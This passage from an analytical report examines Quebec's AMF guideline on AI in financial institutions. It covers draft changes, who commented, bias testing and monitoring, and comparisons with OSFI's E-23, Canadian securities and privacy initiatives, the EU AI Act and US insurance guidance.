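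The final text still addresses the problems with scraped data. The AMF includes the quality of secondary data and intellectual property infringement among the risks that validation triggers should control, and it asks institutions to consider privacy when they choose a system. An institution could therefore treat the property photographs as a serious concern and the summarizer's training data as a minor one.

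The AMF also shortened the list of factors that institutions should include in the rating. Each model's rating is still on the list, but other factors, such as autonomy and possible financial consequences, are now only suggestions. A longer list would have made ratings easier to compare between institutions, but it might also have encouraged some to fill in a form without asking which factors matter for their system.

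The change from annual reviews to "regular" ones could improve the reviews or allow institutions to neglect them. Under the draft, an insurer with 60 AI systems would have carried out 60 reviews a year. If 20 of the systems were risky, only a third of the reviews would have covered them. Under the final text, the insurer could review those 20 twice a year and the other 40 every two years, which is still 60 reviews a year, but with two-thirds covering the risky systems. The insurer could also review every system once every five years, or 12 reviews a year, and argue that this is regular too. It would have trouble defending that schedule for a system whose supplier updates it every month, but the AMF would have to raise the matter.

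### Bias analysis during validation

The draft listed the analysis and correction of bias, and the analysis of discrimination, among the assessments in the validation process. The AMF removed both, and the four examples in the final text cover other subjects, such as explainability and cybersecurity.

Bias and discrimination remain among the risks that should guide an institution's choice of triggers for validation. But a trigger doesn't determine what validators examine once they start work. If complaints from tenants prompted a new validation of a claims system, the validators could cover all four of the AMF's examples without comparing how the system treats tenants and homeowners.

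A trigger based on complaints or results also cannot help before the system has produced any. Suppose an insurer is about to launch a system that will handle 800 claims a month, including 100 valid claims from tenants in older buildings. The system wrongly recommends refusing 10% of those tenants' valid claims, compared with 1% of other valid claims. If validators tested it before launch on 100 past valid claims from each group, they would expect about ten wrong recommendations for the tenants and one for the others, a clear difference. Without this test, if the insurer discovered the problem after three months, the system would already have wrongly recommended refusing about 30 tenants' claims, though adjusters might have corrected some of these recommendations.

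There are reasons not to require the analysis for every system. A program that drafts meeting minutes has no refusal rates to compare, and the AMF's list of assessments is open, so institutions can add others. An insurer could also hardly meet the AMF's separate expectations about discrimination without analysing bias at some point, but it might not do so before launch, when bias would be easiest to correct and would not yet have harmed any clients. The AMF could have kept the requirement but limited it to systems that affect clients.

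### What the AMF added or made explicit

The AMF kept the general expectation of ongoing monitoring but removed the list of specific things to monitor. Instead, it expects institutions to set their own monitoring standards for each level of risk. BLG counts this as the only new expectation in the final version.

The new expectation may create more work than the old list did. A small mutual could have copied the list into its procedures, but now it has to decide what to monitor, how often, and who reviews the results. The advantage is that an institution can fit its monitoring to each system. It might track how often employees reverse a claims system's recommendations, but for an agent that changes clients' addresses, how quickly someone notices a bad change matters more.

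BLG also treats the guideline's coverage of every use of an AI system as new, writing that the guideline "now applies" to all of them. But the AMF writes on its page about the guideline that "it is important to clarify" this point, which suggests that it was explaining what it had originally intended. The draft's expectation that institutions rate all their AI systems fits that reading. Either way, an institution can no longer argue that a tool for screening job applicants or detecting computer intrusions is outside the guideline because no client is involved.

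The final text keeps some fairly specific expectations. For example, the AMF wants a note on any content that an AI system helped generate, and it does not expressly exempt low-risk systems. BLG does not list the note among the changes. The final text doesn't mention clients' consent to the use of their data, so institutions have to look to Quebec's privacy act for rules on consent.

### Who commented

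The AMF lists nine submissions on the draft:

- Three came from insurers' associations: the Insurance Bureau of Canada, the Canadian Life and Health Insurance Association (CLHIA) and the Corporation des assureurs directs de dommages du Québec (CADD), for property and casualty insurers that sell directly to clients.
- Mouvement Desjardins and iA Financial Group, which both include institutions that must take the guideline into account, filed their own.
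- The Canadian Forum for Financial Markets and the Fédération des chambres de commerce du Québec, a federation of chambers of commerce, also commented.
- Fidelity Investments took part, although the AMF did not address the guideline to investment fund managers.
- The Chambre de l'assurance filed the ninth.

No consumer group is on the list, though FAIR Canada and the Union des consommateurs both commented on account transfers in another AMF consultation, which closed on October 8, 2025, a month before the one on AI. Consumer groups may have received fewer complaints about AI than about transfers, because clients notice when a bank takes weeks to transfer their savings, but few know when a model has helped to refuse their claim.

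The Chambre de l'assurance came closest to representing the public. It took over the functions of the Chambre de l'assurance de dommages (ChAD), which oversaw professionals in property and casualty insurance and described its mission as protecting the public. *Positionnement de la Chambre de l'assurance de dommages* (2024) firmly supported regulating how these professionals use AI, and ChAD offered to help develop the rules. ChAD was mainly concerned with its own members' conduct, a narrower concern than the interests of everyone who buys insurance.

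No small mutual or independent trust company filed a comment under its own name. Small insurers may have relied on their associations, but an association also has to represent its largest members, who can more easily afford to comply with detailed rules.

### The argument over detailed rules

Industry groups had objected to detailed rules on AI in another consultation, held by Canada's securities regulators in early 2025. PMAC (2025), the association of Canada's portfolio managers, argued that firms could manage the risks with existing frameworks, and that some already did. It wanted any new standards to be based on principles and aligned with the standards firms already used, to avoid duplication. The Investment Industry Association of Canada's *CSA Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348* (2025) also supports rules based on principles, and adds that regulators should not regulate technology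 itself.

The objection to regulating technology is partly right. An insurer owes a client a fair decision whether an adjuster or a model recommends it, and a separate rule for models could lead to stricter checks on a simple program than on a careless employee. But AI can repeat an error across many more files. An adjuster who misreads an exclusion makes mistakes in his own files, perhaps 80 a month, while a claims system that misapplies it can make the same mistake in all 800 the insurer handles. Rules about testing and monitoring address that difference without favouring any particular technology.

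Duplication can also cost institutions money. If two guidelines describe an auditor's duties in slightly different words, an institution may pay a lawyer to find out whether the difference matters. This argument supports removing only the expectations that also appear elsewhere.

The consumer advocate FAIR Canada (2024), by contrast, supported precise, concrete requirements and a bolder approach in its letter on the AMF's 2024 discussion paper. That paper set out voluntary best practices, so the guideline goes some way towards what FAIR Canada wanted. However, the change from annual to regular reviews made the text less precise. A supervisor can quickly check whether an insurer reviewed a rating in the past year, but deciding whether it reviews ratings "regularly" takes a discussion in which the insurer knows more about the system.

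Legal scholars have focused more on who should write the rules. Mignault and Rousseau argue that existing financial regulators should help set the rules for AI and supervise its use. Their argument supports the AMF's decision to issue a guideline but does not settle how detailed the guideline should be.

### Did the comments cause the changes?

In its decision of March 30, 2026, the AMF mentions changes made to the draft after the consultation but does not explain them. The accompanying notice gives only the general aim of ensuring that institutions treat clients fairly while offering the institutions predictability.

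Some changes fit what the industry had wanted before the draft appeared. Participants in the 2024 consultation asked for principles that scale with risk, as the new schedule for reviewing ratings does. Removing the passages on risk management and internal audit fits the industry's general wish to avoid duplication. But the AMF may have had its own reasons for these changes. For example, it had published its Model Risk Management Guideline only weeks before the draft and may have wanted the two to fit together better.

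Other changes don't fit the pattern. The internal auditors had hoped for a larger role, but the AMF removed the one it had proposed. The new monitoring standards and the explicit statement about scope could add to institutions' work, which suggests that the AMF wasn't simply trying to reduce it.

### More workable or weaker?

The final text is more workable where the draft would have treated very different systems the same way. The draft's yearly review and automatic penalty for scraped data would have been easy to administer, but both could have taken up time on harmless tools. A small insurer with one part-time validator benefits most, because the validator can concentrate on the system that refuses claims.

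Less detail can make the text harder to use. The AMF says it wants to offer predictability, but an institution could predict more from "every year" than from "regularly". Institutions now have to write their own monitoring standards and choose most of their own risk factors. Desjardins has specialists for this, but a mutual might have to hire a consultant to produce something close to the list the AMF deleted.

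An insurer with a good reason could have departed from the draft's annual review, because a guideline leaves room for other methods. But supervisors may treat each expectation as a checklist item, and a cautious compliance officer will probably do the same. The AMF could have reduced the pressure to follow each one exactly by keeping the deleted details as examples.

The final text is weaker mainly because fewer people have a specific duty to question a system. Under the draft, one manager would have been accountable for the whole system, risk managers would have taken part in validation, and internal auditors would have had specific duties. A well-run institution will probably still arrange all of this, since the Governance Guideline encourages similar arrangements. The extra checks were most needed at institutions where the claims department buys, rates and defends its own system, and the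 final text lets those institutions continue more easily.

The removal of the bias analysis matters more than the other changes because clients can do little to replace it. A client can complain about a wrong fact in a refusal letter, but she cannot see how the insurer treated other people. The insurer can compare how the system treats different groups before launching it, which might take a small insurer a few days using old files.

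## How it compares with federal, securities and foreign rules

The AMF's guideline is the first on AI from a provincial financial regulator in Canada, as BLG points out, but many institutions in Quebec must also follow other rules. OSFI's Guideline E-23 sets much the same expectations for federally regulated institutions. The two regulators agree on most internal controls, and the AMF adds expectations about discrimination and communication with clients. Canada has no general AI statute. The European Union has one, which treats credit scoring and life insurance more strictly than the AMF's guideline does but does not class home or car insurance as high-risk.

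### OSFI's Guideline E-23

OSFI published the final text of E-23 on September 11, 2025. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions: banks, insurers, trust and loan companies, and the Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers. The 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions.

E-23 takes effect on May 1, 2027, the same day as the AMF's guideline. OSFI confirms the date in its covering letter. Décary-Kostiw and colleagues give April 1, but this is probably a mistake, because their law firm, Blakes, gave May 1 in an earlier bulletin, *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. Institutions get almost 20 months to prepare for E-23 and almost 13 for the AMF's guideline.

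E-23 covers models, whether or not they use AI. OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques that processes input data to generate results. An insurer's pricing spreadsheet with fixed factors would probably count, although it is not an AI system. For AI, OSFI refers to the same OECD definition as the AMF. It notes that one AI system can contain several models, but it asks institutions to rate the models and has no separate rating for the system.

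An institution should first survey its departments to find the models they use, including those from suppliers. OSFI wants six basic facts about each model, such as its owner, developer and risk rating. For models with more than negligible risk, it wants 11 more, including the data sources, limitations and next review date.

The rating works much as it does under the AMF's model guideline. It reflects inherent risk, and a higher rating means stricter checks.

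The life cycle in E-23 consists of design, review, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. Reviewers should be independent of the developers. An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating measures or can justify using the model anyway.

OSFI has no separate chapter on AI in E-23. Instead, it adds points about AI at several stages:

- Before choosing an AI model, the owner should consider how explainable it needs to be and whether an opaque or autonomous model needs other controls.
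- Data need particular care because AI models can easily pick up unwarranted relationships and reproduce them in their results.
- Monitoring should deal with models that make decisions or change their own parameters without a person's involvement.
- The team that manages model risk should include legal or ethics professionals where appropriate.

OSFI's *Backgrounder* stresses that E-23 does not prohibit any modelling approach. OSFI has also published suggestions that go beyond models. DWW's *OSFI publishes report on AGILE adoption of AI financial institutions* describes a March 2026 report from a forum with the industry. The report proposes priorities for managing AI's risks and opportunities, the first of which is awareness of the threats AI creates.

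### Where the AMF goes further, and where OSFI does

Parts of the AMF's and OSFI's guidelines are nearly the same. Both list the same five things that a risk rating should adjust, in the same order. Both regulators also want institutions to favour tools that contribute meaningfully to decisions, risk assessment or business needs. OSFI released its draft in November 2023, well before the AMF released its own, so the AMF probably drew on it. The overlap helps institutions that have to follow both guidelines.

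| Subject | OSFI's E-23 | AMF's guideline |
|---|---|---|
| What the institution rates | Each model | Each AI system, in addition to its models |
| Provisional rating | Part of the process for new models | Optional |
| Negligible risk | Six basic facts, and a process to approve and track exemptions | A rating, but no entry in the central inventory |
| Accountability | Senior management assigns the roles | One senior executive answers for all AI systems |
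| Withdrawal | Warn those affected, keep the old model for a time and watch for side effects | Withdraw systems that no longer suit the need |
| Discrimination | Bias is a flaw in data or results and a risk to reputation | A list of forbidden variables, prompt correction and reports |
| Clients | No notices or explanations specifically for clients | Notice of AI, access to a person, labels and explanations |

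The last two rows reflect a different idea of risk. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of "adverse financial impact", which includes operational and reputational consequences. Under E-23, an unfair model is therefore a problem mainly because it could hurt the institution. OSFI mentions customers as a factor in the rating and wants data to comply with privacy and other laws. But an insurer could follow E-23 without telling a client that a model had recommended refusing her claim.

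The division of work between regulators explains much of this gap. OSFI supervises the soundness of institutions, while the FCAC oversees how banks treat consumers and the provinces oversee how insurers treat clients. The AMF oversees both soundness and the treatment of clients at the institutions it supervises, so it can cover both in one guideline.

OSFI's guideline is more helpful than the AMF's on what to do when a model fails or is retired. OSFI expects institutions to have contingency plans for a model that becomes unavailable or deteriorates, including procedures for alerting more senior people. The AMF mentions a backup only in its examples of information to record.

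### A life insurer that has to satisfy both

In an invented example, a federally incorporated life insurer sells policies in Ontario and Quebec. It uses 120 models, of which 20 belong to eight AI systems. In its underwriting system, a language model extracts facts from medical reports, and a second model uses them to predict the applicant's risk of death. The insurer also has a chatbot for policyholders.

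The insurer can keep one inventory database for both regulators. It already needs records of its 120 models for OSFI. For the AMF, it can add an entry for each AI system whose risk is more than negligible (at most eight systems) and link each entry to the models that system contains.

A threshold based only on the insurer's own finances could overlook harm to clients. If the chatbot gave 50 clients wrong information that cost each of them $400, they would lose $20,000 in total. A large insurer might consider that negligible, but the clients would not. The insurer should judge the risk to clients separately or use the lower of the two thresholds for both regulators.

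The insurer can probably use the same ratings of individual models for both OSFI and the AMF, because the two suggest similar criteria. It then has to add a rating for each system. If it rated the language model 3 out of 5 and the mortality model 4, a rating of 4 for the underwriting system would be a reasonable starting point. It might choose 5 if the system could refuse applicants without an underwriter. For new models, the insurer should follow OSFI and assign a provisional rating.

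An independent review for OSFI can cover most of what the AMF wants to know about each model, including data quality, explainability and parts from suppliers. But it may miss errors that pass from one model to another. If a language model reads "stopped smoking in 2009" as "smoker", a mortality model that works properly will still miscalculate the applicant's risk. To find such errors, an insurer could follow 200 old files from the medical report to the final premium. This test would also be useful to OSFI, which expects evidence that models work in the environment where the institution uses them.

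Testing overall accuracy is not enough to detect discrimination. Suppose the language model extracts 97% of facts correctly from English reports and 91% from French ones, and a quarter of the reports are in French. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, so it would pass a review that required 95%. A good reviewer for OSFI might still notice the gap, because E-23 calls for data that represent the people the model is for. In Quebec the gap is also a legal concern because language is a prohibited ground of discrimination, so the insurer should measure accuracy in each language.

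| Work done for OSFI | Can it serve for the AMF? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Yes, as a base | Entries for AI systems, with links to their models |
| Model ratings | Probably | A rating for each system |
| Independent review | For the models | Tests of the whole system, cybersecurity and discrimination |
| Monitoring for drift and errors | Yes | Compliance, reputation and results for different groups |
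| Assigned roles | Partly | One accountable executive, and enough knowledge of AI on the board |
| Explanations for reviewers and users | Partly | Plain explanations for clients |
| No equivalent | No | Lists of forbidden variables, notices, labels and access to a person |

The insurer must also decide whether to use the same system in both provinces. If a full review takes 30 working days and the Quebec additions take eight, one national version would need 38 days. Separate versions would need 68 days, with 30 for Ontario and 38 for Quebec. A single version takes less time to review and gives clients in Ontario the same protection as clients in Quebec, but the insurer would have to give up any variable that only Quebec law forbids.

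Following one guideline does not exempt an institution from the other, so the AMF could still question a system that had satisfied OSFI. The insurer can limit the extra work by keeping one file for each system, with OSFI's and the AMF's expectations side by side. Most of the remaining cost comes from letters, chatbots and call centres, which E-23 hardly affects. Closer coordination between the regulators would not remove that cost, because the AMF's guideline protects clients more than E-23 does.

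### Securities firms and Staff Notice 11-348

The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the council of provincial and territorial securities regulators that includes the AMF, has separate guidance for dealers, advisers and investment fund managers. CSA staff published Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348 on December 5, 2024. It explains how existing securities law applies to AI and creates no new legal requirements.

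The staff's main principle is that securities law regulates "the activity being conducted, not the technology itself". An adviser must recommend suitable investments whether the research comes from a colleague or an AI system. A firm may outsource data processing but must itself judge whether an investment suits a client.

The staff apply this principle to different uses of AI:

- An AI system may gather information about investments if the adviser checks the quality of the sources and makes the decision.
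- It may carry out some decisions automatically within narrow limits. For example, if a client's $100,000 portfolio should be 60% shares and has drifted to 66%, a system could sell $6,000 of shares to restore the balance.
- It may not replace the adviser who manages a client's portfolio. The staff did not believe that AI could do this and consistently meet the regulatory requirements "at the current stage of development".

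The last judgment dates from late 2024, and the staff expected their views to change as the technology changed. A firm that wants to automate decisions should consult the staff well before launch, and they may recommend special conditions on its registration.

Firms should also tell clients clearly about any use of AI that may directly affect the services the firm is registered to provide. The AMF's expectations for insurers are more detailed on this point, but the notice is based on more specific law. For example, a firm whose AI system recommends an unsuitable fund may breach a regulation on suitability, while the AMF's guideline relies on a general duty to follow sound practices.

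According to Mondaq's *CSA's Recent Guidance on AI in Capital Markets*, the consultation on the notice asked whether securities law needed to change, and closed on March 31, 2025. The CSA's later work has been narrower. In October 2026 the CSA (2026) proposed a single rule for the computer systems of marketplaces, clearing agencies and similar bodies. It also asked how a second phase of the project should address emerging technologies. Comments are due by January 29, 2027.

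The CSA's *Canadian securities regulators publish summary of 2026 Systemic Risk Survey results* (December 2026) suggests why the subject will probably come up again. It reports that concern about AI was much more common than a year earlier among the 445 portfolio managers and investment dealers surveyed. They worried most about its effect on cybersecurity, including software vulnerabilities and fraud.

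The other concerns companies that exaggerate their use of AI to attract investors, a practice known as AI washing. CSA staff had warned about it in the 2024 notice. *Canadian securities regulators publish report on continuous disclosure reviews* (CSA, 2026) reports an increase in companies that refer to AI, including some that make false or misleading claims about it. The regulators choose companies for review based on risk, so the finding does not show how common such claims are overall.

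### What Canada has instead of an AI act

In June 2022, the federal government proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as the third part of Bill C-27. It would have required risk assessments, records and public descriptions for "high-impact" AI systems. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, ending the session.

The government has since chosen separate laws for particular problems. The Government of Canada (2026) launched a national strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026, and introduced an online safety bill six days later. Lawyers quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* do not expect a new version of the failed act, and one thinks the industry will welcome that.

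The closest thing to a successor is Bill C-36, a privacy bill introduced on June 15, 2026. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) describes it as the third attempt in six years to modernize the federal privacy law for businesses. The bill contains no general rules on AI, but it covers automated decisions that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on people. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* explains that an organization would have to publish a general account of how it uses systems for such decisions, and explain a prediction, recommendation or decision to an affected person who asks. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the same section deals with human review.

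The bill would cover technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment. Unlike section 12.1 of Quebec's privacy act, it could therefore apply when an adjuster accepted an AI system's recommendation to refuse a claim. In this respect the bill is closer to the AMF's guideline. The bill would also set penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The new federal law may have limited effect in Quebec. The current one largely leaves businesses' handling of personal information within the province to Quebec's act, though it applies to banks and to information that crosses provincial borders. If the new law keeps this arrangement, a Quebec mutual insurer might see little change, while a federally incorporated life insurer could have a third set of rules to comply with.

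Bill C-36 was still at second reading in the House of Commons in late August 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*. It cannot take effect until the online safety bill does, because it relies on the regulator that bill would create.

The federal government is considering further rules on transparency. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) invited comments from July 23 to September 23, 2026 on five subjects. Two, AI-generated content and knowing when one is dealing with an AI system, overlap with what the AMF already expects. Rules on two others, tracking serious incidents and the activity of AI agents, would fill gaps in the AMF's guideline.

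### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and applies to many sectors. It specifies which uses are high-risk instead of leaving the rating to each institution. The listed uses that matter most for finance are assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

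A European lender therefore cannot avoid the strict rules by scoring its credit model 3.0 instead of 3.25. But the list can miss harmful uses. It does not include systems that recommend refusing home insurance claims, although a wrong refusal could leave a family unable to repair its house. In Quebec, the insurer should rate such a system and explain its decisions.

Companies that develop high-risk systems must manage their risks, check the training data, keep technical documents and make human oversight possible. Before selling a system, they must assess whether it complies with the Act. Banks and insurers that use these systems must monitor them and tell people when a system is used on them. Before first using a system for credit scoring or for life or health insurance, they must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation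 of the system's role.

The Act also allows developers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The AMF's guideline has no such provision for a Quebec lender that wants to compare its refusals by ethnic group, and leaves the problem to institutions.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its duties on credit scoring and insurance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Institutions planning for these duties can find the current date in the amended text.

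### American and international guidance for insurers

The US model bulletin is closer to the AMF's approach. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the states' insurance regulators, adopted it in December 2023. It applies only where a state's regulator issues it, and more than 20 had done so by 2025. The regulators expect each insurer to have a written program for AI systems that affect consumers, with responsible senior managers, tests for errors and unfair discrimination, and checks on suppliers. The program should also include ways to tell consumers that AI is in use.

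The bulletin lists what the regulator may ask for during an investigation, such as the written program, test results and contracts with suppliers. The AMF's guideline has no similar list. Such a list would help a small mutual in Quebec decide which documents to prepare before May 2027.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* advises regulators on applying the association's existing principles. It is not binding on regulators or insurers. The AMF cites the paper as a basis for the guideline and dates it 2024, the year of the consultation draft, but the final version came out in July 2025. The paper and the guideline both cover governance, robustness, transparency and fairness. The paper also discusses redress, meaning ways for customers to complain and have a wrong put right, which the AMF's AI guideline does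 not cover.

| Text | Force | Scope | What clients get | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMF's guideline | Guidance on a legal duty | All AI systems at four kinds of institution | Notice, access to a person, labels and explanations | None of its own |
| OSFI's E-23 | Guidance | All models at federally regulated institutions | Nothing specific | None of its own |
| Staff Notice 11-348 | Guidance on existing law | AI in securities markets | Disclosure of AI that affects the service | Those in securities law |
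| Bill C-36 | Would be binding | Automated decisions with significant effects | Explanation on request | Up to $10 million or 3% of revenue |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Many sectors, with strict rules for listed uses | Notice, and explanation of some decisions | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches |
| US model bulletin | Guidance, where a state issues it | Insurers' AI systems that affect consumers | Notice through the insurer's program | Those in state insurance law |
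| International supervisors' paper | Advice to regulators | Insurers' use of AI | Nothing directly | None |

Which text helps a client most depends on what went wrong. If a model priced a woman in Lyon out of life insurance, the AI Act would give her a legal right to an explanation once the relevant duties apply, and the insurer could face a large fine for ignoring them. In Laval, she would depend on the insurer following the AMF's guideline, unless the decision was fully automated and Quebec's privacy act applied. If an AI system recommended refusing her home insurance claim and an adjuster agreed, she would have no right to an explanation under the AI Act in Lyon, but the AMF would expect an insurer in Laval to explain the refusal without being asked.
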